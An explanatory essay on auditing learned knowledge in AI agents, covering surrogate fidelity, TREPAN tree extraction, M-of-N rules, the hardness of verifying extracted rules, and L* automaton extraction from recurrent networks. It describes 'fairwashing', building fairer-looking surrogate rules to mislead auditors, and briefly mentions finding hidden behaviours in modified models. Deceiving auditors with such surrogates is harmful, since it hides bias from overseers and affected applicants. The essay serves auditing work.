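# Extracted rules and neural representations as ways to check and audit what an AI agent has learned

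## Two forms of learned knowledge and three ways to check them

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, picks an action, and then observes the situation that follows. Its policy is the mapping from situations to actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. A numerical reward follows each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. What the agent learns can be stored in a neural network, as a large collection of numbers called weights, or in explicit rules, such as a decision tree, a short program, or a paragraph of instructions in English. Nobody wrote the weights, and neither they nor the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each input, have a stated meaning. Both forms can produce the same behaviour, but researchers disagree about which one makes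 it easier to check whether the agent has learned the right thing.

A standard exercise in the field makes the difference concrete. A pole stands on a cart, and a controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Many times a second the controller reads four numbers and chooses a push. Here is one policy, with invented weights:

| Reading (right is positive) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cart position, in metres | 0.1 |
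| Cart speed, in metres per second | 0.3 |
| Lean of the pole, in degrees | 1.0 |
| Swing of the pole, in degrees per second | 0.4 |

The controller multiplies each reading by its weight, adds the products, and pushes right if the sum is above zero and left otherwise. The other version of the policy is a single-line rule to push right if the pole leans right and left otherwise.

The table and the one-line rule usually agree. But suppose the cart is at rest in the middle and the pole leans 2 degrees to the right while already swinging back left at 10 degrees per second. The weighted sum is 2 − 4 = −2, so the table gives a push to the left, which slows the swing, whereas the one-line rule gives a push to the right, which speeds it up.

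A person can still reason about four weights, but a modest network for the same job, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,610 adjustable numbers. Writing numbers out does not by itself make them understandable. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a linear policy for a toy driving task both as a call to a saved file, which hides the arithmetic, and as a few lines of Python that show all nine coefficients. The Python is easier to inspect, but a reader still has to work out why the car's speed is multiplied by −30.830.

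### Who checks, and what they need to see

Verification means proving by machine that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. For the pole, the specification might be that it never leans more than 12 degrees if it starts within 5 degrees of upright. Engineers usually do this work, and they need the specification, equations for how the cart and pole move, and the complete policy in either form. They do not need to understand the policy, because the proof does not depend on anyone's interpretation of it.

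Validation means judging whether the behaviour is what people want. A controller could satisfy the specification above and still drive the cart off the end of the table, because whoever wrote it forgot to include the table. Only someone who knows what the controller is for can catch that, and they need to watch the behaviour or read a description of it that they can follow. Researchers have tested with human subjects whether people can follow descriptions written as formal rules.

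A self-check is the agent's own test of a new piece of knowledge before it keeps it. Suppose the agent comes up with a new rule, "if the pole is swinging fast to the left, push left". It can run a hundred simulated trials with the rule and a hundred without, and keep the rule if the pole stays up longer with it. This requires a safe place to try things, a score, and knowledge that comes in separable pieces, as rules do. A training step on a network typically shifts many weights at once, so the agent can compare the network before and after the step, but it cannot easily remove one lesson and leave the rest.

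An audit is verification or validation done by someone other than the system and its trainers, such as a regulator or a hired evaluator. The auditor's usual difficulty is getting access to the system. Some auditors see only its outputs, some get a description prepared by the owner, and a few get the weights.

### Fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that someone builds to imitate a network. The network is then the teacher network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, who take the measure from work by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik in 1996, define it in a form equivalent to this:

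fidelity(c) = (1/|X|) × (number of inputs x in X for which c(x) = b(x))

Here c is the surrogate, b is the network, X is the set of test inputs and |X| is its size. For example, if the one-line pole rule is the surrogate and it chooses the same push as the network in 940 of 1,000 recorded situations, its fidelity is 0.94.

That number doesn't show which 60 differ. The disagreement is harmless if the 60 are moments when the pole is almost vertical and either push would do, but if they are all moments when the pole is swinging back fast, the rule goes wrong in the situations that decide whether the pole falls. The score also depends on the choice of X. Recordings of a good controller contain very few near-falls, so a surrogate can score well on those recordings and still be useless in a near-fall.

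Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a surrogate agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who cannot tell which tenth can trust neither the surrogate nor the network. This seems too strong for an engineer who has both models and can easily list the disagreements and inspect them. It does apply to an outsider who gets only the surrogate and a score.

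Rudin also points out that two models can produce the same outputs for entirely different reasons. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, and in the data Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race. A surrogate could therefore reproduce such a model's predictions quite well using a rule about race that the original model does not contain. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. That may be true, but the linear model could not establish it.

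### Replacing a network or describing it

How much the missing 6 percent matters depends on which model is running. Engineers can replace the network with the surrogate and let the rule push the cart, as Kohler and colleagues do with small programs and others have done with decision trees extracted from game-playing networks. Anyone who reads the rule is then reading the system itself, and any proof about the rule applies to the system. The 60 disagreements no longer mislead anyone, because the network isn't running. The rule still has to keep the pole up, and its fidelity to the network is at best a hint of whether it will.

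The surrogate may instead only describe the network, which still makes the decisions. In each of the 60 cases, a reader of the rule would then expect the wrong push.

Aïvodji and colleagues show what a dishonest owner can do with this gap. They imagine a company that fears an audit of an unfair model and looks for a rule list, a chain of if-then statements tried in order, that mimics the model but looks fairer. Their algorithm searches for lists that minimise

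(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets how much fairness counts against fidelity, and λ penalises long lists. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a given decision. On US census income records and on criminal records from Florida, the search turned up rule lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

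A surrogate can match most of a network's decisions without reproducing its bias. Suppose a network decides on applications from 500 men and 500 women, and approves 250 of the men and 190 of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points. A surrogate that copies every decision except that it approves 60 of the refused women has a fidelity of 0.94 and no gap. An auditor who reads only the surrogate will miss the bias in the network that decides the applications.

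### Readability and simulatability

Readability is how easily a person can follow a description. Researchers measure it by the description's size (in rules, tree nodes or bytes) or by how well people perform tasks using it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and measured the share of correct answers.

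That survey tested simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do on a given input. The term comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which notes that it covers both the work of following a single decision and the size of the whole model. These can differ greatly in a decision tree. A full tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each decision contains 1,023 questions in all, so anyone can trace one decision in a minute, but very few people could remember the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues measure both by machine, using the time a policy takes per decision for the first and its size in bytes for the second.

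An auditor can explain why the controller pushed left at a particular moment by following one path. But to show that the controller never pushes left in a given kind of situation, the auditor has to read every path or have a machine do it.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. People who call a model readable now tend to limit its size. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of ordinary decision trees so that a person can work through them.

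Explanations can also be checked without a person. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation alone, by adding up the effect it assigns to each input, and score how close they get on new data. They concede that this measures how informative an explanation is, not whether anyone understands it. They also deliberately damage explanations to test which existing quality scores detect the damage. One established score fails to detect a shuffled explanation, and scores that reward simplicity are better for the damaged version than for the intact one, so a good simplicity score is not evidence that an explanation is true.

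### Readable from the start, or examined as it is

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin argues for building models that people can read from the start, rather than describing networks afterward. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse, at least for structured data with meaningful columns. The main example is a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. With that many factors, if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, well over half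 of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin admits that such searches are computationally hard and that readable models take more expert labour to build.

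Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason why simple models often perform as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime or illness, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The argument is weaker where the answer is not noisy (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair), and Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language. The pole-balancing task falls somewhere between. Its four readings have plain meanings, which helps Rudin's case, but the right push in a given situation depends little on chance. An agent that works from camera images or text is much closer to the chair example.

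In an interview with AIhub, Rudin said that nobody currently knows how to make large language models interpretable, and that black boxes are acceptable where a person can check the output afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. It passes its predictions through a layer of concepts chosen to be understandable to people, which takes up 4 percent of the parameters. Another model, trained for the purpose, labelled the training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times the training compute. The concept layer's overhead also stayed small and fixed as the model was scaled up. Still, the result is a set of labelled contributions plus an unlabelled remainder, which is far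 less simple than a model made of three short rules.

The opposing camp keeps the network and examines it directly. One reason, which Lipton gave early on, is that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better medicine if the transparent model performs worse. A newer reason is that networks may be less opaque than almost everyone assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Nick Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of one neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, though Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Cammarata objects that much recent work trains a second model to approximate the network and then studies the second model. Rudin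 objects to the same practice but would discard the network, whereas Cammarata would keep it and discard the approximation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that reading neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models without extracting any rules.

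*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many standard methods for reading networks can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A reading is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned until someone has tried the same method on an untrained network and found no plausible explanation.

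The other reason is the number of active neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token, or piece of text, for its predictions to stay nearly the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number grows about twentyfold. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, a person trying to follow a single decision would have far more of them to get through in the largest model.

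## TREPAN and its successors: drawing a decision tree from a trained network

Rule extraction is a way around that volume of detail. Researchers keep the trained network and produce a much shorter description of what it does. They have worked on this since the 1980s and sort their methods into three families, for which Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give the usual names. Decompositional methods look inside the network and derive rules for its individual units. Pedagogical methods ignore the inside: they submit inputs, record the network's answers, and learn rules from the pairs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. Eclectic methods combine the two. One might read the weights to find out which inputs matter, for instance, and then query the network about those inputs only. (For recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, researchers extract automata instead.)

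### Reading rules off the weights

A single unit is enough to show how the first family works. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, uses one with five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are true, subtracts 9, and switches on if the result is above zero. Three rules describe it completely. It switches on if

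- x1, x2 and x3 are true, or
- x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, or
- x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false.

Under the second rule, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. x3 can only raise it and x4 has no effect, so the unit is on whatever those two inputs are. The rule needs its condition on x5 because the total could otherwise fall to −3.

The computation needed to find such rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each input can appear in a rule as true, as false, or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's activation, which reduces the number to 2ⁿ. That is about a million for 20 inputs, and it still doubles with each added input.

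The three rules can also be stated more simply. The unit is on when x1 is true and at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. A condition of the form "at least M of these N things hold" is called an M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built an extraction method around such rules. The method translates an expert's rough rules into a network, corrects the weights through ordinary training, and turns the corrected network back into rules.

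The method first groups each unit's incoming links by similar weight and gives every link in a group the group's average. It drops the groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on, then retrains the units' thresholds, with the weights frozen, to correct the errors these changes introduce. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count with a threshold, and simplifies that to a plain M-of-N rule where it can. In one of their examples, a unit has seven links, three with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. Suppose the unit switches on when the weights of its active links total more than 11. All four light links and one heavy link total only 10.5, while two heavy links total 12.2. The light links therefore never matter, and the rule is that at least 2 of the 3 heavy links must be active.

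This works only if units are almost always fully on or fully off, and if training mostly preserves their original meanings. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their networks, which began as rules. Craven objects that hidden units in ordinary networks often take intermediate values, and that a single meaningful feature is often spread over many units.

One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The method extracted nine rules, which they call "somewhat murky", from a network of about 3,000 links. An older method that lists sufficient combinations of links one by one produced 322 rules on average. Biologists could also learn something from the nine rules, which left out a set of conditions about the twist of the DNA helix that the experts' original rules had required.

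On the examples used for training, the M-of-N rules agreed with the promoter network 99 percent of the time, and with a network for a second DNA problem 93 percent of the time. When Towell and Shavlik counted only the examples the network got wrong, agreement fell to 10 and 31 percent. These figures come from few cases, since the networks made few mistakes on examples they had trained on, but they suggest that the rules are a poor guide to a network's errors. The promoter problem has only two answers, so when the rules disagree with a network that is wrong, the rules are right, which makes them a good replacement for the network.

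### TREPAN, step by step

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a pedagogical method that extracts a decision tree without these assumptions. TREPAN only needs to submit inputs to the network and observe the class assigned to each, so it also works on other kinds of classifier.

An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 has a fixed set of examples. It picks the question that best separates the classes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this on each part. The examples soon run out. If it starts with 300, a node four questions down receives about 19 on average, and the next question rests on those 19. TREPAN can get more examples from the network whenever it needs them. It proceeds like this:

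1. The network classifies all the training examples, and its answers replace the original labels, even where the network is wrong.
2. TREPAN picks the node to expand next. C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts another, whereas TREPAN takes the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone.
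3. It tops up the examples at that node to at least 1,000 with made-up inputs, and the network labels them. Each made-up input has to satisfy all the answers on the path from the root to the node. TREPAN draws the other values at random, following how often each value occurs in the training data.
4. It finds the best single yes-or-no question, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. The result is often an M-of-N question.
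5. It turns a new node into a leaf once the queries show, with 95 percent confidence, that the network gives at least 95 percent of the inputs there the same class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

To see how the second step works, take a node that 40 percent of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.9. It scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that only 10 percent reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05 and goes first. Because of this ordering, a tree that hits the size limit has already spent its questions where they seemed likely to gain the most fidelity. (Researchers have since measured what such limits cost on tens of thousands of small controllers.)

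The stopping rule is loose, because up to one input in twenty at a leaf may still get a different answer from the network. About 59 identical answers are enough to make a node a leaf, since a run that long would happen a little under 5 percent of the time if the network gave one class to exactly 95 percent of the inputs there.

### One split, with and without queries

Suppose that a network decides when a warehouse robot stops, and that TREPAN is working on the node for robots that are carrying a load. Only six training examples reach it:

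| Person near | Wet floor | Dim light | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | stop |
| yes | no | yes | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop |
| no | no | no | go |
| no | yes | no | go |
| no | no | yes | go |

With these six examples, C4.5 would ask whether a person is near. The question separates them perfectly, so that branch would end there.

TREPAN first draws 994 more inputs. In all of them the robot carries a load, and each of the other three features is present half the time, as in the table. All eight combinations now appear about 125 times each, including two that were missing. The network outputs "go" when a person is near but the floor is dry and the light is good, and "stop" when nobody is near but the floor is wet and the light is dim. So the question about the person now matches the network's output only three times out of four.

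The thesis version of TREPAN compares questions by information gain, the amount by which a question reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. Here a perfect question would gain 1 bit. "Is a person near?" gains 0.19 bits. Adding the wet floor gives either "at least one of the two" or "both", and each gains 0.31. Adding dim light then gives "at least two of the three", which gains the full bit. The network's answer therefore depends on how many hazards are present, which the six examples could not have revealed.

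Craven acknowledges that TREPAN's made-up inputs miss connections between features, because it draws each feature separately. If the lights are dim only at night, when the warehouse is empty, then a quarter of the made-up inputs describe a person in dim light, which never happens. The tree may use some of its questions on such cases. TREPAN reduces the problem by re-estimating the feature frequencies at nodes where the training examples differ clearly from those higher up.

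For agents, there is often a better source of queries. Craven points out that a robot's saved sensor readings can be used without knowing what reward followed, because the network supplies the answers. The thesis also applies TREPAN to a network that had learned to control elevators by reinforcement learning. However, saved readings from a good controller contain few near-accidents.

### What the trees achieved

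Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 sequences), and classifying members of Congress by their votes (435 members). The figures are averages on examples held back from training.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 |
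|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

On every problem, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on the promoters problem was not statistically significant.

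Counting questions somewhat understates the size of TREPAN's trees, since one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's (36 conditions against 155), but its promoter tree is larger (about 24 against 11). Craven and Shavlik conclude from the sizes that their trees are about as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they did not test this on readers.

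We can also use the table to work out how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. With two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. On heart disease, the network is wrong on 15.5 percent of cases, the tree is wrong on 18.2 percent, and they disagree on 5.9 percent. Both must therefore be wrong on (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9 percent of cases, so the tree repeats about 90 percent of the network's mistakes. On promoters, the same calculation gives only about 40 percent. Someone who studied the promoter tree to learn where the network goes wrong would miss most of the network's errors and find others that the network does not make.

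A surrogate with high fidelity can also still be inaccurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. Measured by R², the share of variation a model accounts for, the linear model scored 0.92 on the network's predictions but only 0.67 on actual costs. The network scored 0.87 on actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate was less accurate than a linear model made without the network. This result comes from a single dataset, and TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

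### Back inside the network

TREPAN's trees don't show how the network reaches its answers. Trieu and Son return to the hidden layers with xDNN(ASP), which turns a network into a logic program. Working backwards from the output, a tree-learning program first looks for thresholds on the last hidden layer's activations that predict the network's training labels. It then looks for thresholds on the previous layer's activations that predict whether each of those thresholds is met, and repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs.

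Their small example is a network that has learned "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The output is 0 when one unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372, which happens when one unit in the first hidden layer is at or below 0.223 or above 0.746. The low range corresponds to both inputs being 0, and the high range to both being 1. Six rules cover the whole chain, and a reader can follow the logic through the middle of the network.

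For the main test, Trieu and Son used 1,000 artificial examples with ten features, of which only the first two mattered. Five networks reached accuracies of 95.1 to 96.3 percent, and the rules extracted from them reached 92.6 to 94 percent. A decision tree learned directly from the data reached 84.4 percent. When three features mattered, the networks scored 90.3 to 92.3 percent, but the rules fell to 80.7 to 83.4 percent.

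These are accuracies, and Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the network's accuracy with that of the rules, rather than by counting how often the two give the same answer. Their measure therefore leaves the rate of agreement uncertain. If a network is right 96.3 percent of the time and its rules 94 percent, the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 percent of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. For the best rule set on the harder problem, the range is 75.3 to 91.5 percent.

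The program also grows in proportion to the network, and its makers concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye. They instead counted automatically how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that few units mattered, so they cut one network from 128 hidden units to 10 without losing accuracy.

### When a formula is the network

All of these methods approximate. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks that a person can, under strict conditions, read exactly. The method uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are simple sums, cut off at 0 and 1:

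- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)
- not x = 1 − x

A neuron can compute the same sums. With two inputs weighted 1, a bias of −1, and an output limited to the range 0 to 1, it computes "x and y". Inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, as they do in the logical formula. With a bias of 0, the same neuron computes "x or y".

The whole network is a formula only if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, every neuron uses this cut-off, and every weight is exactly −1, 0 or 1. Each neuron's bias must also take one of two values. A neuron with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 is an "and" if its bias is 1 − p and an "or" if its bias is n, with "not" in front of each input whose weight is −1. Any neuron that fails these conditions needs an approximation, and the whole formula may then no longer be exact.

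Ordinary training does not produce whole-number weights like these, so Leandro compared three ways to get them on six standard datasets. Two always produced whole-number weights, but usually left neurons that matched no logical operation. The third succeeded in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. No method averaged more than 71.4 percent accuracy on any dataset.

Only one formula in all the experiments matched its network exactly. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying cartoon figures, and is equivalent to "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular shape or colour. Its accuracy on the problem was 97.2 percent. The goal of rule extraction has always been a short formula with perfect fidelity, but so far the experiments have produced one only for this toy problem.

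### How hard it is to check someone else's rules

An auditor often receives a set of extracted rules without the program that produced them or the data it used. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, works out how hard it is to check such a set by computer. Each rule has the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". The conditions can be ranges for single inputs, inequalities that combine several inputs, or M-of-N conditions. The networks use the common ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

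| Question | Does the checker need the network? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given rule hold for every input? | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Could any network obey all the rules at once? (consistency) | no | co-NP-hard |
| Do the rules leave at most one possible output for each input? (exhaustiveness) | no | co-NP-hard |

In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has short evidence that anyone can check quickly. For the first question, the evidence is a counterexample, an input on which the rule fails. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, and "hard" means at least that hard. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

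Wurm proves the first result by turning a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 if and only if the input makes the formula true. The rule "the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when no input makes the formula true. A fast rule checker could therefore quickly decide whether a logical formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem.

The other two questions are about the rules alone. The rules "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0 and do not specify the output at x = 2. Such problems are easy to see in two rules but can be very hard to find in a set of 300. The exception is a set containing only rules such as "raising x never lowers the output". A network that always gives the same output satisfies all such rules, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

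Wurm also proves a limit on what rules can capture. If a finite, consistent set of the rules described above fully determines a ReLU network's output, that output must be constant. This is because such rules only restrict which outputs are allowed in each region, so wherever the output slopes, the function could change slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. The limit matters much less for a network that chooses between left and right than for one that sets a steering angle, because the proof needs an output that varies smoothly. The limit does not apply to formulas such as "in this region, the output is 2x + 1", since they tie the output to the input.

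Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Craven describes two from the 1990s, by Stephen Gallant and Sebastian Thrun. Both methods pass ranges of values through the network to see whether any input covered by a rule could lead to a class other than the one the rule predicts. They do not accept false rules, but they treat hidden units as independent, so they sometimes fail to confirm a true rule.

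The hardness results describe the worst case, and a small network may be easy to check. They imply that a network's owner generally cannot prove a rule true as briefly as a critic can prove one false, which takes a single input. An auditor who queries the network at random 3,000 times without finding a failure can be 95 percent confident that the rule fails on less than 0.1 percent of inputs of the kind tested, but this result does not extend to other kinds of input. An auditor who has the rules but no access to the network cannot test their fidelity at all.

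A decision tree saves the auditor some of this work. Every input follows exactly one path to one class, so a tree cannot contradict itself or leave an input without an answer. The auditor still has to check whether each path matches the network. A TREPAN tree with 15 questions has 16 paths, each a rule the auditor could try to verify. Some will fail, because TREPAN accepts leaves with exceptions and its trees matched the network on at most 96 percent of test cases on average. A list of the inputs where each path fails would therefore be more useful to the auditor than a verdict of true or false.

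## Turning recurrent networks into automata and Python programs

A tree like TREPAN's handles each input separately and remembers nothing. Many agents need memory. A robot that has already unlocked a door should act differently from one that hasn't, even if both see the same corridor. A recurrent network provides memory by reading a sequence one item at a time and keeping a list of numbers, its state. At each step it computes

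new state = g(old state, new item)

For a yes-or-no task, a second function turns the final state into "accept" or "reject".

A finite automaton works in the same way but has a fixed number of states, often few enough to draw. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for every state and symbol, and a list of the states that count as "accept". A turnstile is an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

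Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that a recurrent network is a state machine, though possibly with infinitely many states. An automaton can replace it if those states fall into a few groups and all the states in a group lead to the same answers, whatever input follows. For example, a network that tracks whether it has read an even number of a's may pass through thousands of slightly different states that all mean "even so far". If the task requires unlimited counting, as with parentheses nested to any depth, no finite automaton can do it.

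### L* by hand

Weiss and colleagues extract automata with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a teacher that can answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher determines whether a given string belongs to the language, the set of strings the automaton should accept. For an equivalence query, the teacher determines whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that set. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

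Suppose that strings consist of a's and b's, and that the language is all strings with an even number of a's. L* starts with the empty string and its one-letter extensions:

| String | In the language? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| a | no |
| b | yes |

The empty string stands for the start state. The string "b" gets the same answer as the empty string, so L* provisionally treats b as leading back to the start state. The string "a" gets a different answer, so it must lead to a new state. L* then extends "a" and finds that "aa" is in the language and "ab" is not. These answers match the two known states, so the automaton is complete. It accepts in the start state and rejects in the other. Reading an "a" switches between the states, and reading a "b" leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms the automaton after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

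Now let the teacher be a trained network with a flaw. No training string contained more than two a's, and the network learned to accept everything except strings with exactly one a. It is perfect on its training data. The five membership queries get the same answers as before, so L* builds the same automaton. This time, however, there is a counterexample: the automaton rejects "aaa" and the network accepts it. L* had treated the empty string and "aa" as the same state, but one more a leads to rejection after the first and acceptance after the second. So L* adds a column:

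| String | Accepted? | Accepted after one more a? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |

The three different rows give three states. Every further extension matches one of these rows, and the new automaton describes the network exactly. It also shows the flaw clearly, because after two a's the automaton accepts whatever follows.

### Finding the counterexamples

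Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings, and random ones rarely reveal a difference between the network and the automaton once the automaton is nearly right.

To search for differences between the network and L*'s automaton, Weiss and colleagues divide the space of possible network states into regions. Treating each region as a single state gives them a second, cruder automaton, which their program explores alongside L*'s. Suppose two strings put the network in the same region but put L*'s automaton in different states. L*'s automaton is always as small as possible, so some ending must make it accept one string and reject the other. The program adds that ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network and L*'s automaton classify either extended string differently,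 that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

Every counterexample is a real string, and every state in the extracted automaton corresponds to a real difference in the network's behaviour. But the network and the automaton may still differ when the search finds no more conflicts. In one run, the program stopped at two states for a network that had learned a five-state language.

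The program found the right automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, it recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. An older method, which divides every dimension of the state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

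The more interesting results came from networks that looked finished. The three in this table had scored 100 percent on both their training and their test strings:

| Task | Training strings | Test strings | A string the network wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 2,000 | 25.net | 134 |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between | 20,000 | 2,000 | aca11 | 118 |
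| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | 2,000 | [S, | 441 |

The program found within seconds that the network accepted an email address without an @, which is an obvious mistake. Random sampling found no mistakes in 400 seconds. The test set probably missed such strings because it came from the same source as the training set. Weiss and colleagues made invalid addresses by applying up to nine random edits to valid ones, which would seldom produce a string as short as "25.net".

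In the digits task, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. Someone who had stopped there would have had a small, readable description that looked correct but missed the network's error. It took another 85 seconds of searching to find the string "aca11", which exposed that error.

The automata themselves were less useful. When a network has not learned the intended rule, L* keeps adding states until time runs out. The 118-state automaton for the digits task matched its network almost perfectly, but few people could follow it, and the 134-state automaton for email addresses did little better than chance even on the training strings. The more useful output of these runs is the list of misclassified strings, which an engineer can quickly confirm one by one. A large automaton is also a warning that the network may not have learned the intended rule, since each extra state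 reflects something the network really does.

Weiss and colleagues reached the limits of finite automata with balanced parentheses. Each counterexample led L* to add one more level of nesting, and the process could have continued forever. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) instead extract grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting in a couple of rules. Their method needs only the network's accept-or-reject decisions, so they could apply it to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, even though a transformer keeps no running state for a program to divide into regions.

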